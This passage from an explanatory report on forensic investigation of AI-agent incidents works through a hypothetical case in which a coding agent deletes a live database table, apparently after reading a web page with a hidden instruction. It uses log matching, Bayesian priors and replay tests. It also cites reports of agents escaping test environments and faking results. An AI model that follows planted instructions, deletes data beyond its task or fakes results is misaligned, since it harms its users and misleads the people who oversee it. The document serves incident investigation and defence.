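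These grades are most useful as a check on overconfident reports, but like the C-Scale, they don't measure how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. Amazon made Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the cloud service, so even complete logs from Amazon alone could not reach E3. That limit is sensible when outsiders have to trust the result, but it would be too strict for a manager who must decide that week whether to change an engineer's permissions.

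### The EU's rules on logs and incidents

The European Union's AI Act contains logging rules for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions but would usually exclude an ordinary coding agent. Article 12, which Sharif quotes, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it does not prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

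According to Sardianos and colleagues, the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. It also sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, even when a causal link to the AI system is only reasonably likely. A company may therefore have to report an incident long before it can choose between the rival explanations.

Six months could be too short for an investigation. In the fictional case of Mr X, police seized the computer five months after the download, and many Horizon disputes began years after the transactions. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years after the full logs are gone. The hashes could confirm that a surviving copy of a log was genuine, but they could not restore a lost one.

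The EU has also dropped the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI by creating a presumption of causation that the defendant could rebut. This would have helped people who didn't hold the records, unlike the presumption in the Horizon cases that computers worked properly, which helped the side that did. The European Commission's withdrawal notice appeared in October 2025, so a claimant cannot rely on the directive's presumption when a company's missing logs make the cause hard to prove.

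## Which methods carry over, with a worked investigation

Investigators have to use the records that exist, because new logging standards cannot help with an incident that has already happened. Most of the methods they use come from cases involving people and ordinary software.

### Seven methods, applied to agents

| Method | On agent logs | Reason | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check | Needs changing | Permissions show what an agent could do, but not how often it does it | AWS outage |
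| Search for compromise | Needs changing | Planted text is easier to find than malware, but the agent may have ignored it | Cline |
| Positive reconstruction | Works | Identifiers link a tool call to its result, and the transcript gives the order of events | OpenClaw examination |
| Absent traces | Often fails | The same request can leave different traces, and some logs last only a day | OpenClaw examination |
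| Timing | Works for what acted, fails for who asked | Software keeps a pace that people cannot, with or without a person's instructions | MJ Rathbun |
| Independent records | Works | A forger would have to alter records that different organisations control | Hugging Face intrusion |
| Stated propositions | Needs changing | What acted and what made it act need separate propositions | AWS outage |

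The feasibility check is much less useful for ruling out an AI agent. In R v F it made remote hacking very unlikely, but an agent with an engineer's token can do almost anything she can, so the check rules out the agent only if its settings blocked the action. Otherwise the investigator needs test runs to find out how often the agent takes such actions.

Searching for signs of compromise is easier in agent logs, but finding them proves little by itself, as with the infected files on Matthew Bandy's computer.

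Positive reconstruction was the most convincing part of Ali's work on R v F, and it carries over best. A transcript can show the sequence of messages, commands and replies in more detail than a disk usually does. The transcript has to be genuine, though, so independent records are very important for checking it.

Absent traces are harder to use than in the case of Mr X, because the examiner also needs to know how often the agent would have left the trace.

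If the model is still available, an investigator can replay the task many times under conditions close to the original and count how often the agent takes the same action. The older cases had no real counterpart to this method, because nobody could rerun events with a human suspect such as Aaron Caffrey.

An investigator's choice of methods depends on their access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A white-box investigator has the model's weights and training data. A grey-box investigator has the prompts, logs and tool calls of a system that uses someone else's model. A black-box investigator sees only inputs and outputs. OpenAI had white-box access after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Scott Shambaugh had black-box access. The company with the deleted orders table has grey-box access, which Dehghantanha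 and Homayoun consider the most common.

They suggest grading confidence in a conclusion by how much access the investigator has. In their invented example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider reports with high confidence that poisoned training data was the cause, the firm reports its part with medium confidence, and an outside regulator can reach only a low-confidence conclusion.

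This is a useful warning to outsiders, but access is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The provider's conclusion in the example depends on tracing behaviour back to training data, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say such techniques are often approximate and hard to reproduce. A grey-box company with a good database log could be surer about which process deleted its table than a provider could be about why the model did it.

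### Preserving the records and the model

On the morning after the deletion, the company has to decide what to copy first. Digital examiners traditionally start with the evidence that disappears soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems in a list of nine kinds of evidence, which begins with the memory of the processors running the model and ends with its training data. They also note that the longest-lasting evidence, such as training data, is often the most informative about the cause but the hardest for the victim to get.

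For the deleted table, a sensible order would be:

1. Block the token, so that nobody can use it again, but leave the laptop and the agent's software running.
2. Copy the laptop's working memory, which may still contain part of the agent's prompt or traces of malware.
3. Copy the agent's runtime logs, transcripts, settings and memory notes, and record a hash of each copy.
4. Ask the model provider and the cloud provider to preserve their records for that night.
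5. Save the database's log, the latest backup, and every web page or ticket the agent read.
6. Record which model the agent was using, with its exact version and settings.

Restarting the agent could destroy evidence, as it does with OpenClaw's older logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put an agent's traces and memory seventh on their list, among the longer-lasting evidence, but some of OpenClaw's records last only an hour. The software's retention settings are a better guide to how long evidence will last than any general ranking.

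The model itself is harder to preserve, because the provider can update or withdraw it without telling the company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that connects an action to the model version, settings and retrieved material behind it. Without one, the company can save the version name that the provider reported and start its replays quickly. An open-weight model on the company's own hardware would be better. Shah found that a local model repeated a run exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

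### Listing the explanations

The investigator now turns the rival explanations into propositions that exclude one another:

- Engineer: she typed the deletion command outside the agent.
- Agent instructed: the agent issued the command, and the engineer had asked for the deletion or for a task that plainly included it.
- Agent unbidden: the agent issued the command without such a request, and would have done so without any planted text.
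- Planted text: the agent issued the command without such a request, and would not have done so without text that someone had hidden in material it read.
- Outsider: someone else used the token without going through the agent.
- None of these: for example, a forgotten clean-up job held the same token, or an intruder gave the agent orders through the engineer's account.

The propositions need the words "would have" because an agent might read a hidden instruction to delete a table that it was going to delete anyway. If the propositions said only that the agent "read planted text" and "acted unbidden", both would be true in that case.

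Kotsoglou and Biedermann distinguish the alternatives an examiner considers and rules out from those the examiner dismisses without considering. The second group is usually much larger, and a reader of the report cannot see it. Including "none of these" as an option at least acknowledges it. An examiner can eliminate every alternative only when the full set is known and small enough to check. The company can check all of its own scheduled jobs but not everyone who might have copied the token.

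"None of these" therefore has no reliable probability, so the calculation below leaves it out, and the percentages assume that one of the other five explanations is true. The investigator can still report how much support each leftover possibility has. *Considering 'technically possible' alternative meanings for data traces* proposes six categories for this, based on the objective support available in the case. A clean-up job that did hold the token would belong in a different category from a fault that nobody has reason to suspect.

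### What each explanation predicts

Before reading the records closely, the investigator writes down what each explanation predicts. This makes it harder to adjust the predictions afterwards to fit a favourite suspect. The investigator then finds three things in the records.

The first is a match between two logs. The agent's transcript contains a tool call that deletes the orders table, and the database's own log contains the same command one second later. The database sends its log to a separate account that neither the engineer nor the agent can change. If the agent issued the command, this match is very likely, though part of the transcript could have been lost. If the engineer or an outsider issued it, somebody would have had to add a false tool call to the transcript.

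Second, the engineer did not ask for a deletion in any of her saved messages. Four of the explanations predict this. The lack of such a request would be surprising if she had instructed the agent, although she could have done so through a channel the company has not searched.

The third finding is that the agent had read planted text. While trying to fix the failed database update, it opened a web page about the error, and the page contained a hidden instruction to delete the table and rebuild it. The planted-text explanation guarantees this finding, which would be a coincidence under the other explanations.

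Vink says such probabilities can come from publications, experiments done for the case, or an expert's experience. The company could search its agent's earlier transcripts to estimate how often the coincidence happens. If 10 of 200 transcripts contained planted text, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%. The company would have to use judgment to estimate the probability that somebody added a false tool call.

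The investigator gives the five explanations equal priors, multiplies the three probabilities in each row, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. All the probabilities are invented.

| Explanation | Tool call matches database log | No deletion request | Planted text read | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00045 | 0.05% |
| Agent instructed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00225 | 0.3% |
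| Agent unbidden | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0405 | 4.7% |
| Planted text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 94.9% |
| Outsider | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00045 | 0.05% |

The probability that planted text caused the action is now about 95%, and the probability that the agent acted without being told to is about 5%. Many investigators would stop here and report that a malicious web page had hijacked the agent.

The international standard ISO 21043-4, as Kotsoglou and Biedermann quote it, requires an examiner with more than two propositions to assign a likelihood ratio to each pair. The five explanations here make ten pairs. In one, the findings are 90 times as probable if the agent acted without being told to as if the engineer typed the command, and that ratio comes entirely from the matching logs. In another, the findings are 20 times as probable if planted text caused the deletion as if the agent acted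 without being told to. That ratio comes entirely from the web page, so the conclusion about the cause depends on that one finding.

### Replaying the run

To test that finding, the investigator reruns the agent from the moment it opened the page, 50 times with the page unchanged and 50 times with only the hidden instruction removed.

The agent needs something to delete, so the investigator restores the latest backup to an isolated test system. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) warns that a text record is not enough for a precise replay when a run involved hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed. The agent's memory also has to match what it had in the original run. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw's standard instructions tell the agent to read its two most recent daily notes when a session starts. A replay that starts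 a new session a week later would load the wrong notes unless the investigator restored the old ones.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that search for information. It deletes one document from a list of ten search results and replays the run from there, with all the earlier steps unchanged. It attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document. That inference is sound only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document still in the list, so the investigator here compares two sets of 50 runs. Both sets should restart the agent in the same way, because restarting can itself affect the outcome, as Canale and Soulis recognise.

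The investigator counts a run as a deletion if the orders table is missing from the test database when the run ends. Shah recommends fixed rules like this over asking another model to judge the outcome, because that model would add its own errors.

The agent deletes the table in 18 of the 50 runs with the hidden instruction and in 15 of the 50 without it. The probability of necessity, which here is the probability that the agent would not have deleted the table without the instruction, is then:

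(0.36 − 0.30) ÷ 0.36 = 0.17

The true rates could be anywhere from about 24% to 50% with the instruction and 19% to 44% without it. The ends of those ranges give a probability of necessity anywhere from zero to about 0.6. The investigator would need about 960 runs in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six percentage points.

### Why the planted text had seemed decisive

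Planted text and unprompted action by the agent were equally likely explanations for the deletion until the web page raised the odds to 20 to 1 in favor of planted text. The ratio of 20 correctly measured how surprising it would be to find planted text if it had nothing to do with the deletion, but it could not show what the agent does after reading such text.

The mistake was giving the two explanations equal priors. Suppose the agent attempts the same repair 1,000 times, and planted text appears in 50 of those runs. According to the replays, the agent would delete the table in about 300 runs even without planted text. For the priors to be equal, planted text would have to cause another 300 deletions, but it appears in only 50 runs.

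The replays suggest that planted text causes about three actions, or 6% of 50. The prior odds of planted text against unbidden action are therefore 3 to 300, or 1 to 100. Multiplying by the same ratio of 20 gives odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%, which agrees with the probability of necessity.

The agent seems to have had a reason to delete the table that didn't depend on the web page. The update kept failing, and deleting and rebuilding the table is a crude way to get past the error. Blocking the web page would therefore prevent few future deletions. Removing the agent's permission to delete live tables would prevent nearly all of them.

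The replays don't rule out that the agent followed the hidden instruction that night, even if it would have deleted the table anyway. To find out which text the command came from, the investigator would have to trace each part of the command separately, as *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* does. The error message could have supplied the table's name, and the web page the idea of deleting it.

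### Allowing for a false record

The calculation assumed a 1% chance that the transcript would contain a matching tool call if the engineer or an outsider had issued the command. That may be too low, because OpenAI's transcripts contained false records and the engineer could have edited this transcript on her own laptop. Suppose the probability is 20% instead.

With equal priors, the probabilities for the engineer and the outsider each rise from about 0.05% to about 1%. They are still small because the same table used a prior for planted text that was far too high, which left little probability for the other explanations. The last two columns below correct this by setting the prior for planted text to one hundredth of the prior for each other explanation.

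| Explanation | Equal priors | Equal priors, false record more likely | Corrected prior | Corrected prior, false record more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.05% | 1% | 0.9% | 13% |
| Agent instructed | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4% | 3% |
| Agent unbidden | 4.7% | 4.7% | 78% | 59% |
| Planted text | 94.9% | 93% | 16% | 12% |
| Outsider | 0.05% | 1% | 0.9% | 13% |

With both changes, there is about a one-in-four chance that the agent did not issue the command, which neither change alone would have revealed.

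Equal priors probably make the engineer's 13% too high, because an agent that deletes the table in 30% of replays is a more likely culprit than an engineer who has never deleted a live table. But that argument assumes the agent was running at 02:14, which is in doubt if the transcript is false. The 13% is probably also too low in one respect, because it assumes only a 5% chance of finding the planted text if the engineer did it. If she forged the tool call, she might also have planted the text to give the agent a motive.

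Published incidents are not enough to set the priors either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody knows how many ordinary runs to compare these with, or how many incidents went unnoticed.

Finding another record would help more than refining the guess. Suppose the model provider confirms that its model returned the deletion command to the engineer's account at 02:14. If the probability of such a record is 0.95 when the agent issued the command and 0.01 when either the engineer or an outsider did, the probabilities of those last two explanations each fall from 13% to about 0.2%.

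The provider's record is weak evidence of the cause, because it would be much the same whether the agent acted on its own or because of planted text. The company would still need the replays, however many independent records it had.

### Wording the findings

Vink gives a model sentence for reporting a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the findings are if one proposition is true than if the other is. This wording includes both propositions and avoids the prosecutor's fallacy. An expert witness should normally report only the ratio. A company that must act on its own investigation can also say which explanation it thinks most probable, as long as it gives the assumptions behind that opinion.

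Categorical statements such as "the logs prove that the agent did it" are best avoided. ISO 21043-4 allows a categorical opinion under strict conditions but forbids the examiner to state it as fact. Kotsoglou and Biedermann call this a contradiction, because an opinion that excludes every alternative already has the weight of a fact.

A report should also state the actor and the cause in separate sentences. In R v F, the jury's last question was about the paragraph of Ali's report that separated deliberate copying from automatic downloads. If Ali had written only that F was responsible for the images, the report would have hidden that distinction.

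The word "knowingly" also needs care when applied to an agent. *Formulating propositions in Trojan horse defense cases* uses it to describe people. The company's replays measure only how often the agent deletes live tables, so they are not evidence that the agent did so "knowingly".

Wijk and colleagues have two good habits. They often state a limitation in the same sentence as the finding it affects. For example, they say that all or nearly all of the agents in the attack ran on two models, but that they cannot exclude a small contribution from others. They also put any paraphrase of the agents' reasoning in curly brackets, so that readers do not mistake it for the original text. This distinction matters when a single word could change who seems responsible.

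For the deleted table, the findings might read:

The engineer's coding agent very probably issued the command that deleted the orders table. The command appears in the agent's transcript and, one second later, in the database's own log. This match is 90 times more probable if the agent issued the command than if the engineer typed it, or 4.5 times if transcripts are false in as many as 20% of such cases. The model provider's record of the command, which neither the agent nor the engineer could normally have edited, is about 95 times more probable if the agent issued it. Why the agent did so is less certain. The engineer's saved messages contain no request for a deletion. The agent had read a web page with a hidden instruction to delete the table, but in tests it deleted the table in 18 of 50 runs with that instruction and 15 of 50 without it. The agent would therefore probably have deleted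 the table anyway, although the tests are too few to rule out a substantial effect from the instruction. The investigation did not establish who wrote the hidden instruction, whether anyone gave the agent instructions outside the saved messages, or whether the provider changed the model before the tests. It found no sign of an intruder, but could not check everyone who might have had a copy of the token.
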